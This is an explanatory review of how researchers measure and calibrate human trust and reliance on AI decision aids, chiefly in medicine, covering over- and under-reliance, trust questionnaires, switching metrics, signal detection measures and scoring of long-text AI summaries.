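# Testing and calibrating human trust in AI decision aids: simulations, trials and metrics

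## What it means for trust in a decision aid to be calibrated

A decision aid gives advice on a question that a person then decides. A person's trust in an aid is calibrated when it matches how well the aid performs, so that they follow sound advice and disregard the rest. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, began studying this kind of trust in the 1980s because of accidents and near-accidents with automated systems. Much of the newer evidence comes from medicine.

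Suppose a radiologist reading a mammogram has to assign a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks, and software suggests one. If she adopts a wrong suggestion, a tumour may go unexamined, or a healthy woman may have a needless biopsy. The same harms may follow if she overrules a correct suggestion with a wrong grade of her own. The first error, following wrong advice, is called over-reliance, and the second, rejecting correct advice, is called under-reliance. Both can be counted case by case.

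Experiments have found many cases of each. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to give the product credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters chose the error rate, so the size of the drop does not apply to any product on the market.

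Dermatologists, by contrast, relied too little on AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, about 10%. Their accuracy rose by an average of 1% with the aid.

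### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that the aid will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Most later work uses this definition. Trustworthiness is how well the aid actually performs the task. Reliance is the observable behaviour of following the aid's advice.

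Lee and See used a model from social psychology to distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. In this model, beliefs about the aid shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of using the aid also affect this process, so trust influences reliance but does not determine it.

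Usage logs are an unreliable measure of how much people trust a decision aid. A doctor alone on a night shift with forty scans to clear may think the software is poor and still accept its grades, because checking each one would take until morning. A colleague who thinks highly of the same software may never use it, because it takes minutes to load and the patient cannot wait. Lee and See describe this second situation more generally, as one where operators trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it.

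*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers have no agreed definition of appropriate trust and often confuse it with appropriate reliance. The review also describes early evidence that the two differ. In 1994, Bauhs and Cooke found that giving people information about an expert system improved the match between their confidence in the system and its reliability, but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

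*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), a pilot study, found a similar gap. It gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 short fictional cases each, with an AI recommendation that was right in 10 of the 21. Before learning which recommendations were right, the clinicians rated the wrong ones 0.77 points lower than the right ones on a seven-point trust scale, but they still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong ones. They rejected 112 of the 680 right ones, counting unrecorded answers as rejections. Overall, they accepted 66% of the recommendations, although only 48% were right.

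The gap is more striking because one of the three questions behind the trust score asked how likely the clinician was to act on the recommendation. These are averages, so they do not show that any particular clinician distrusted a recommendation and followed it anyway. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their credentials.

### Misuse, disuse and the two parts of calibration

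Parasuraman and Riley distinguished these failures in 1997, using "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. They traced much disuse to false alarms, especially where designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, and the alarm catches every fault but also sounds on one healthy flight in a hundred. About ten of every eleven alarms are then false, so a crew that learns to ignore them has good reason to. Poor reliance is therefore not always the user's fault. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for designers and managers automating whatever they can and leaving the operator with the rest.

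Lee and See argued that people misuse automation when they trust it beyond what it can do, and disuse it when they trust it too little. Among their examples of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in while a faulty navigation system took the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers are an example of disuse.

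They then distinguished two ways in which trust can match capability. A person's overall level of trust can be right, which they call calibration, using the word in a narrow sense. Trust can also rise and fall with the aid's capability from one situation to another, which they call resolution.

In a hypothetical example, an aid grades 300 scans. It is right on 90% of the 200 ordinary scans and 60% of the 100 that show dense tissue, which makes 80% overall. A radiologist who trusts it at 80% on every scan is right about its average accuracy but not about its accuracy on either kind of scan. If she would grade 75% of either kind correctly on her own, following the aid on every scan gives 240 correct grades, while following it on the ordinary scans and grading the dense ones herself gives 255. Trust is fully calibrated only when it matches the aid's accuracy overall and varies with that accuracy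 from case to case.

Lee and See add that people can trust one function of a system and not another (functional specificity), and that their trust can change as the system's capability changes (temporal specificity). When a hospital replaces its scanner, the software may suddenly work better or worse, and the staff's trust should change accordingly.

A trusting disposition does not by itself prevent calibrated trust. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of automation failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. This is only one experiment, but it is a reason not to screen users by how trusting they are.

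Calibrated trust is different from confidence calibration, which is a property of the AI. An AI's confidence is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, of the lesions it labels malignant with 80% confidence, 80% are malignant. Users of such an aid can still ignore the percentages, or treat 60% and 95% alike. Conversely, people who have worked with an overconfident aid for a year may have learned to discount its numbers. Users can draw on accurate probabilities to calibrate their trust, but researchers have to measure separately whether they do.

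### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and the judge-advisor arrangement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. It can lead people to act on a wrong prompt or to overlook a problem because no prompt appeared. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which the AI marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. In the mammography study, however, experience protected readers only partly, so it would be unwise to assume that senior staff are safe from automation bias.

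Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice because an algorithm produced it. Part of it seems to be a harsh response to mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an error, even though the system was still performing within expected bounds. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for disease in the oesophagus disregarded correct AI suggestions and ended with a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. The researchers infer that algorithm aversion was probably a factor, but an examiner may also overrule a correct suggestion because she has misread the image.

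To tell whether advice changed someone's mind, an experimenter needs to know what they thought before seeing it. In the judge-advisor arrangement, the person (the judge) commits to an answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments of this kind. In 499 of them, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's recommendation. Clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these cases, and 379 of those final diagnoses were right. In the 104 cases where they did not switch, 33 final diagnoses were right.

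The first answers also show that clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones across the whole study, which a plain comparison of accuracy would hide. In 33 of those cases the clinician had at first agreed with the AI, so following its recommendation cannot explain the change.

### Why testing the AI alone is not enough

Calibration describes how well a person's trust in an aid matches the aid's reliability, so testing the aid alone measures only one of the two. Software that is right nine times in ten would have the same accuracy report in a clinic where staff accept all its recommendations as in one where they accept none.

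*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases with or without a large language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians who did not have it, so a hospital that tested only the model would have overestimated the benefit of giving it to physicians.

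Under-reliance is one explanation, but the scores do not establish it, because the physicians might also have asked the model poor questions. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* points out that neither this trial nor a later one on treatment decisions showed whether physicians would change a first decision after seeing AI advice. In the later trial, the model improved physicians' performance, but they still did not outperform the model alone.

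A validation therefore starts by recording people's first answers, the aid's advice, their final answers and, separately, the trust they report. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found only 5 studies that measured clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes together, and notes that without data on decisions and attitudes it is hard to explain why performance did or did not improve.

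The next step is to compare what people did with a standard for what they should have done, given the information they had. If the comparison shows a fault, the testers change something, such as the display or the training, and measure again on fresh cases. Without the standard, they can't tell whether the change helped. For example, a warning label that cuts reliance by a fifth is an improvement only if people relied on the aid too much, and even then it may reduce their reliance on good advice as much as on bad.

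### The objection that trust is the wrong target

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, doubt that calibrated trust is the right goal for much of what people now do with AI. Their example is a hiker at a fork in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An aid recommends the left path, correctly identifying it as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker followed correct advice, but that is little help in judging whether the decision was good.

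Benk and Sokol start from the premise that trusting an aid is only one way to manage uncertainty. A hiker in fog could also wait for it to clear, turn back or call someone with more experience. Following Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, they treat taking AI advice as delegating, which is one of several strategies for deciding how to decide, alongside rules, routines and small reversible steps. Calibration assesses only whether the aid deserves to be trusted with the decision.

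This seems right, and it affects how to design a test. Choudhury and colleagues cite research by Sivaraman and colleagues in which intensive-care clinicians accepted parts of an AI's treatment advice, rejected other parts or delayed acting. An accept-or-reject button can't record any of these responses. Still, a hospital that has installed an aid needs to know whether its staff delegate to it in the right cases, whatever other strategies they use.

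Calibration also assumes that someone knows which advice was correct. Benk and Sokol call a problem small-world when one can list its possible states and consequences, and large-world when these are neither known nor knowable. Finding the length of a path is a small-world problem, but they think no one can answer the question of which path will not end in a head injury.

That goes too far for many practical cases. Nobody can say whether this hiker will fall, but a rescue service with records of several thousand wet-weather hikes could work out how often people fall on each path, and researchers could score an aid against those frequencies. This case fits Benk and Sokol's definition of ambiguity (probabilities that are unknown but knowable), which they place inside the small world. Their premise holds where no comparable cases exist.

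They also argue that calibration needs a fixed standard, whereas an AI may change the beliefs, preferences or goals by which its user would judge it. Whether a tumour is present does not depend on what the radiologist wants, but a patient who discusses treatment options with a chatbot may end up wanting something different. Testers can record the patient's goals beforehand, but this is the "artificial stability" that Benk and Sokol criticise.

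The argument depends largely on the premise that calibration treats the decision frame, meaning the objectives and alternatives, as fixed and leaves only the question of whether to trust the aid. The best reply uses Lee and See's functional specificity. The aid was trustworthy about distance but had not been shown to be trustworthy about safety in a storm. A hiker who took "shorter" to mean "better" trusted the aid on a question it had not answered. On this reading, the hiker's trust was miscalibrated after all. Benk and Sokol could answer that noticing the unasked question is the hard part of the decision, and that a measure of reliance on single recommendations would never have caught the failure. The second point holds for most existing experiments.

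The mammography result is hard to reconcile with the claim, drawn from Keren and Bruine de Bruin, that a decision is nearly trivial once someone has structured the problem. The categories were fixed and the right answers were known, but very experienced radiologists still got fewer than half of the grades right when the suggestion was wrong.

Benk and Sokol grant that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, so their objection limits its scope. They expect defenders to propose better formal foundations, such as the decision-theoretic framework of Guo and colleagues, but answer that this framework assumes known utilities and an optimal benchmark, and so works only when the problem is already settled. Anyone planning a validation can check for this limit at the outset by asking whether a reference answer exists or will exist, whether the user's goal stays the same during the task, and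 whether the test offers the options that people have at work. Grading mammograms meets the first two conditions, and a careful tester can meet the third. Advice on whether to change careers probably fails the first two, and a calibration score for it would apply to a simpler question that the experimenters had substituted.

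## Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI this way. Reliance is easier to observe because it consists of decisions, but counting how often people follow advice does not separate good reliance from bad.

### Trust questionnaires

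The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has seven statements that express trust in a system, for example that it is dependable, and five that express distrust. Jian and colleagues found that people who rated the trust statements high tended to rate the distrust statements low, so they treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. Some researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score, while others report trust and distrust separately.

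Scharowski and colleagues tested whether the scale's single score is valid. In an online experiment, 1,485 people observed interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated the AI on the scale. A single factor fitted their answers poorly, and the fit became acceptable only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as separate factors.

A single average can therefore hide a real difference. On a seven-point version, someone with no strong view who rates all 12 statements 4 scores 4.0. Someone who finds the aid dependable but is also wary of it, and so rates every statement 6, scores 4.3 after the distrust items are reversed. Reporting separate trust and distrust scores would show the difference and requires no extra questions. However, the participants only observed and made no decisions, so the experiment can't show whether either score predicts reliance.

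Scharowski and colleagues cite another estimate that more than half of publications reword the questions, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Researchers rarely check that the new wording still measures the same thing. Other scales are harder to adapt to a new setting. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), an older overview, describes one by Schaefer that concerns robots and includes a question about whether the robot acts as part of a team. By contrast, a scale by Adams and colleagues has only two questions, one of which is whether the user trusts the machine's outputs. It is quick to fill in, but two answers can't separate trust from distrust or one function of an aid from another.

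Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems* that existing scales suit an operator supervising a machine in one fixed setting, whereas people now work with systems that adapt to them. Their own questionnaire, MATRIX, covers how well the machine supports the person, such as whether it detects that the user has missed relevant information. In a pilot, people searched news documents for a terrorist threat with help from a language model, and they gave higher scores to the version the researchers had made more responsive. These results are early, and because the questions concern the machine's qualities, MATRIX probably measures perceived trustworthiness more than trust.

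Even a sound trust score is hard to compare with an aid's accuracy because the two are in different units. It is unclear, for example, whether 5 out of 7 is too much trust for an aid that is right 80% of the time. Mehrotra and colleagues found that about 40% of the studies in their review compared self-reported trust with the system's capability, most often by varying the capability and checking whether trust changed with it. Chen and colleagues, for example, gave participants systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. This method shows whether trust moves in the right direction but not whether its level is right, since trust can rise a little when a nearly perfect system becomes perfect and still be far too low. Testers can get an answer in the same units as accuracy by adding a question such as "In how many of the next 20 cases do you expect the aid to be right?"

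Trust scores often fail to predict behaviour, partly because a score summarises many cases while reliance varies from case to case. Two radiologists may both rate their trust in an aid at 5.5 out of 7, even though one follows it where it is accurate and the other where it is inaccurate.

A trust score may also reflect something other than a judgement of the aid's accuracy. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Workload and the other influences that Lee and See described further weaken the link between scores and behaviour. About 20% of the studies that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed used both questionnaires and behavioural measures, and the two diverged in one of these studies, by Zhang and colleagues. Researchers need to examine people's decisions to tell whether they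 relied on an aid well, though questionnaires can help explain why they relied on it as they did.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Suppose clinicians in the judge-advisor arrangement make 1,000 decisions with two possible answers, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. When the advice matches their first answer, they keep that answer.

| Before the advice | Decisions | What people do next |
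|---|---|---|
| Both right | 580 | Keep the shared answer |
| Person right, AI wrong | 120 | Keep their own answer in 72, switch in 48 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 220 | Switch in 154, keep their own answer in 66 |
| Both wrong | 80 | Keep the shared answer |

The clinicians' first answers are right in 700 cases (70%) and the AI's answers in 800 (80%). The final answers are right in 580 + 72 + 154 = 806 cases (80.6%).

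The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice. Here it is 862 of 1,000, or 86.2%, but this doesn't show heavy reliance, because in 660 of those cases the clinicians had already chosen the same answer before they saw the AI's advice. A study that records only final answers can't separate those 660 cases from the 202 in which clinicians changed their minds.

The switch fraction deals with this by counting only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. People switched to the AI's answer in 202 of 340 such cases, or 59.4%. The fraction does not distinguish the 154 switches that corrected a mistake from the 48 that introduced one.

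Some researchers try to account for whether the AI's advice was correct. The most common behavioural measure in the review by Mehrotra and colleagues adds the cases where people agreed with correct advice to those where they disagreed with wrong advice. In a two-answer task this total equals the number of correct final answers (734 + 72 = 806), so it adds nothing to a report that already gives accuracy. Zhang and colleagues instead checked whether people agreed with the AI and switched to its answer more often when its stated confidence was high. This is more informative because it tests whether reliance varies from case to case as it should.

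When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice. The weight of advice is the distance from the first answer to the final one, divided by the distance from the first answer to the advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

If a radiologist measures a nodule at 20 mm, the AI's estimate is 30 mm and she settles on 24 mm, the weight is 4/10, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. Because the absolute-value bars remove the sign, the weight would also be 0.4 if she had moved away from the advice, to 16 mm. It is safer to leave the bars out, so that moving away gives −0.4. The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first answer and unstable when the two are very close. Like the switch fraction, it does not account for whether the advice was right.

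### Time, checking and physiological signals

Software can also log how long people look at advice before they answer, and whether they open the evidence behind it, such as the full scan or a cited guideline. Viewing time alone is ambiguous. A clinician who accepts a recommendation in two seconds may not have thought about it, or may have already reached the same conclusion. One who takes a minute may have been interrupted.

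Records of checking are more useful when the tester combines them with records of correctness. For example, if clinicians never opened the full image in most of the 48 cases where they gave up a right answer for a wrong one, the problem is that they did not look. If they usually opened it and followed the advice anyway, they could not tell that the advice was wrong, and a reminder to check would probably achieve little. Raees and Papangelis complain that researchers design ways to make people engage with advice but barely measure how they engage, so there is little published evidence on how these two problems compare.

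Researchers also record gaze, heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity. They can do this continuously without interrupting the task, which is useful in settings such as driving, where stopping someone to fill in a form would be dangerous. But the same signal can have several causes. A radiologist who keeps looking back at a region the AI has marked may doubt the mark, or may accept it and want to see how far the lesion extends. A racing heart may come from distrust of the aid, a frightening scan or having just climbed the stairs.

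Brain imaging is also an ambiguous measure of trust. Scharowski and colleagues cite imaging research that linked trust to brain areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss. This gives some support for treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes. But activity in a "fear" area doesn't establish that a clinician distrusts the software, since the clinician may fear for the patient. Physiological data can show when something changed during a task, but testers still need decisions or answers to find out what changed.

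### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that had objective measures of appropriate reliance and found three ways of defining it. Ten used what the reviewers call the traditional view, which defines over-reliance and under-reliance using only the AI's advice and the person's final answer. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. This view also uses the person's initial answer, and it includes only cases where either the person or the AI, but not both, was initially right. The remaining two used the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

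The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes. The table shows what each outcome is called under the three views and how many of the 1,000 decisions it accounts for.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 80 |
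| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 66 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 154 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 48 |
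| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 72 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 580 |

In the dominance view, a clinician who replaces a wrong answer with the AI's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance", which is confusing because over-reliance ordinarily means following wrong advice. Anyone comparing results across studies has to check which sense the researchers used.

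In tasks with more than two possible answers, a person can switch from one wrong answer to another. For example, a radiologist might grade a mammogram 2, then change it to 3 because the AI says 3, when the right grade is 4. The table's top row includes both her and people who kept their first answer, so it doesn't show that she switched.

Final accuracy is the most common metric, appearing in 16 of the 22 experiments. Over-reliance appears in 13, relative AI reliance in 10 and relative self-reliance in 9. Under-reliance, the agreement fraction and the switch fraction appear in 8 each. Five experiments report accuracy within disagreement cases, which is 226 of 340, or 66.5%, in the example. Raees and Papangelis excluded experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the other metrics are presumably rarer in the field as a whole.

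More experiments measure over-reliance than under-reliance. This is worrying because a team that tracks only over-reliance can improve its figure by getting people to ignore the aid.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The metrics of the appropriateness view are relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). RAIR is the rate at which people switched to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. RSR is the rate at which people kept their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

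RAIR = switched to right advice / (switched to right advice + kept a wrong answer) = 154 / (154 + 66) = 70%

RSR = kept a right answer / (kept a right answer + switched to wrong advice) = 72 / (72 + 48) = 60%

RAIR and RSR need to be read together, because someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never does has the reverse. If a person switches to the AI's advice at random, the two figures add up to 100% on average, however often they switch. The clinicians' figures add up to 130%, so they had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. The dermatologists in the Küper study had a RAIR of only about 10%.

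The traditional metrics lead to a very different conclusion about the same 1,000 decisions. The AI gave wrong advice 200 times, and the final answer matched it in 48 + 80 = 128 cases, so over-reliance is 64%. It gave right advice 800 times, and the clinicians rejected it in 66 cases, so under-reliance is 8.25%. By these metrics, the clinicians seem to have a serious problem with over-reliance and hardly any with under-reliance.

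Most of that contrast comes from cases in which the advice changed nothing. In 80 of the 128 over-reliance cases, the clinician had already given the same wrong answer alone. The under-reliance rate looks very low because its denominator includes 580 cases where the clinician was right from the start and had no reason to reject the advice. When the advice differed from their initial answer, clinicians followed wrong advice 40% of the time and rejected right advice 30% of the time. Rejecting right advice still led to more wrong decisions (66) than following wrong advice did (48).

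The 64% is a poor guide to how the advice affected people's decisions, but it can still be useful. A hospital may reasonably want to know how often wrong advice ends up in the final decision, whether or not the clinician would have erred without it.

Papers also define the same metric differently. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis divide both traditional metrics by the number of initial disagreements, and count as over-reliance only right answers that people gave up. On that definition, over-reliance in the example is 48 of 340, or 14.1%, and under-reliance becomes the larger of the two, at 66 of 340, or 19.4%. The simplest protection is to publish the counts for all eight outcomes so that readers can calculate any of these figures.

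### Signal detection: telling good advice from bad, and leaning towards it

A rise in RAIR may mean that people have become better at recognising correct advice or more willing to accept advice in general. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied the theory to people who receive AI advice. In disagreement cases, accepting right advice counts as a hit, so the hit rate H equals RAIR. Accepting wrong advice counts as a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate F equals 1 − RSR. The standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out for a different problem (when a language model should act), are:

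d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. With H = 0.70 and F = 0.40, z(H) is 0.524 and z(F) is −0.253. The sensitivity d′ is therefore about 0.78 and the criterion c about −0.14.

Sensitivity is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. At zero, people would accept right and wrong advice equally often. A value of 0.78 is modest. Under the model's assumptions, a clinician who compared one right and one wrong recommendation, both contradicting her, would pick the right one about 71% of the time.

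The criterion measures whether people generally lean towards accepting advice (negative values) or towards their own answer (positive values). It is zero when RAIR and RSR are equal. A slight lean towards the AI is sensible here because the AI is right in 220 of the 340 disagreements. How far people should lean also depends on how serious each kind of error is.

Suppose a hospital adds a warning label to the aid, and afterwards RAIR falls from 70% to 60% while RSR rises from 60% to 70%. d′ is still 0.78 and only the criterion has moved, from −0.14 to +0.14, so the clinicians have become warier of all advice but no better at spotting bad advice. Their final accuracy falls from 80.6% to 79.6%, because right advice is more common than wrong advice when they disagree with the AI. The hospital might still announce a success, because over-reliance by the traditional count drops from 64% to 58%.

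Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks ranging from judging skin lesions to spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases. Under the signal detection formulas, these averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a criterion of about +0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and strongly favoured their own answers.

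The researchers compared this with an arrangement in which a second person who has not seen the AI's advice settles any disagreement between the first person and the AI. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, and against it in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong. The same calculation gives a d′ of about 0.48 and a criterion of about −0.31.

The arrangement with a second person was more accurate in all ten datasets. Berger and colleagues attribute this both to people being poor at telling right advice from wrong and to their relying on advice too little. Too little reliance seems to account for most of the gap, because average sensitivity is nearly the same in both arrangements and the average criterion is very different. This is only a rough reading, since averages over ten unlike tasks can hide differences in sensitivity within each task.

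These measures are hard to use on individuals. A clinician who reads 40 cases like those in the example would meet about nine in which she was wrong and the AI right, and about five in which she was right and the AI wrong. With so few, she may easily switch every time or never, which gives a rate of 100% or 0%, where z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people can tell AI teammates from human ones, used a common correction, adding 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. Nine hits out of nine then become 9.5 out of 10, or 95%. With only nine trials, though, the correction has a large effect on the result, so it is usually better to report d′ for a group.

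The formulas also assume that the evidence for right and for wrong advice is normally distributed with the same spread. A tester can't check this with a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates. If people also rate their confidence in each final answer, the tester can check the assumption by calculating both rates at several levels of confidence.

### Measuring the influence of advice

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, argue that researchers should measure how much advice changes people's decisions and whether it changes them for the better. They propose 14 metrics based on the eight outcomes, and apply them to four studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw AI advice and decided again. They report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the participants listed for each study add up to 314.

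Their influence index is the chance-adjusted agreement between people and the AI after the advice, minus the same figure before it. In the 1,000 decisions, raw agreement rises from 66% to 86.2%. If both answers are equally common, people and the AI would agree half the time by chance, so the adjusted figures are 0.32 and 0.72 and the index is 0.40.

Two other metrics correspond closely to RSR and RAIR. Automation bias is the chance of giving up a right answer for wrong advice, divided by the chance of keeping it. Self-anchoring bias is the chance of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, divided by the chance of switching. Values well above 1 indicate a bias. In the example, automation bias is 0.65 and self-anchoring bias is 0.39.

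| Study | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Final agreement | Influence index | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias | Appropriate influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 274 | 80% | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.90 | −0.05 |
| X-ray | 7 | 78% | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| ECG | 21 | 70% | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| MRI | 12 | 80% | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 6.94 | −0.59 |

The X-ray and MRI studies best show why the approach is useful. Final agreement with the AI was almost the same in both, at 72% and 71%, but the influence index was 0.27 for X-rays and zero for MRI. The radiologists reading MRI scans agreed with the AI mostly because they had reached the same diagnosis alone. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only about one time in seven, which corresponds to a self-anchoring bias of 6.94.

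The exact values are less reliable. Seven orthopaedists read 12 X-rays each, so the highest influence index in the table is based on about 84 decisions. The zero for MRI is also odd, because when Campagner and colleagues split the same study by the clinicians' expertise and the type of support, every subgroup had a positive index, between 0.04 and 0.15. They also describe automation bias in the ECG study as particularly high, at 0.30, although by their own rule a value below 1 does not indicate bias.

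They prefer their bias ratios to RAIR and RSR partly because the ratios use the whole sample, not just the disagreement cases. This seems a weak advantage. If the example had another 1,000 cases in which clinicians and AI agreed, the automation bias ratio would rise from 0.65 to 0.66, but the added cases would provide no more information about how clinicians respond to wrong advice.

The last column, appropriate influence, is the hardest to interpret. It is the share of cases in which people relied on the aid appropriately, corrected for chance. When the person and the AI were both right, the case counts as appropriate only if the person's confidence rose after seeing the advice. When both were wrong and the person did not change the answer, it counts only if confidence fell. Including these cases is useful because RAIR and RSR leave them out, and a wrong answer that a clinician doubts is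 safer than one she is sure of.

But it also penalises people who had no reason to change. A radiologist who is certain of a correct diagnosis, and stays certain when the AI confirms it, counts as a failure of appropriate reliance. That may explain why appropriate influence was negative (−0.22) in the X-ray study even though the odds of an error were half as large with the aid. A negative value does not establish that the advice did harm, so testers who use the metric should also report the change in accuracy.

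### Advice in the form of long text

All of these counts can be used only when an answer is either right or wrong and a person can accept or reject the recommendation. A language model may give a doctor a two-page summary of a patient's history in which some statements are right, some wrong and some arguable. Raees and Papangelis note that nearly all research on reliance metrics concerns classification tasks, and generative AI often has no fixed correct output to score against.

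The user may also have no first answer. A doctor usually asks for a summary to avoid reading the file, so she has no draft of her own to compare it with. Without a first answer, there are no disagreement cases from which to calculate RAIR and RSR. A tester can ask her for a short list of expected findings before showing her the summary, but this changes the task, because having just gone through the file leaves her better prepared to spot mistakes.

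Testers can instead score the text claim by claim. Experts split it into factual claims and mark each one right or wrong by checking it against the file. The software logs which claims the doctor checks, for instance by opening the test result behind a statement. The tester then compares the final document with the original to see which claims the doctor kept, corrected or deleted.

Suppose a summary contains 20 claims, 4 of them wrong. The doctor checks 5 claims, corrects the one wrong claim among them, and keeps everything else. Three of the four wrong claims remain, so over-reliance is 75%. An accept-or-reject measure would record only that she accepted the summary with edits, which sounds like careful use. The log also records that she corrected the only wrong claim she checked, so the problem lies in which claims she chose to check.

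Under-reliance is harder to score this way because a doctor may delete a true statement that is irrelevant, so the tester has to ask her why she deleted it. A wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong appointment date, so experts should also grade the severity of each error before the test begins. A summary can also mislead by leaving something out, which counting its claims won't detect. The experts therefore need a second list, of facts the summary should have included, to check the final document against.

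The software can also log copying. In the pilot of the news-document task, Lee and colleagues found evidence that participants had copied and pasted responses. Copying does not prove over-reliance, because the passage may be correct and the person may have read it closely. But if the logs also show that the person never opened its source documents, a correct report is due more to the model's accuracy than to the person's judgement.

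## Working out how much reliance would have been right

RAIR, RSR and the other counts all sort cases by whether the advice turned out to be right. A clinician deciding whether to accept a recommendation does not know that, so to judge how well she used the advice, a tester needs a standard she could have met with what she knew at the time.

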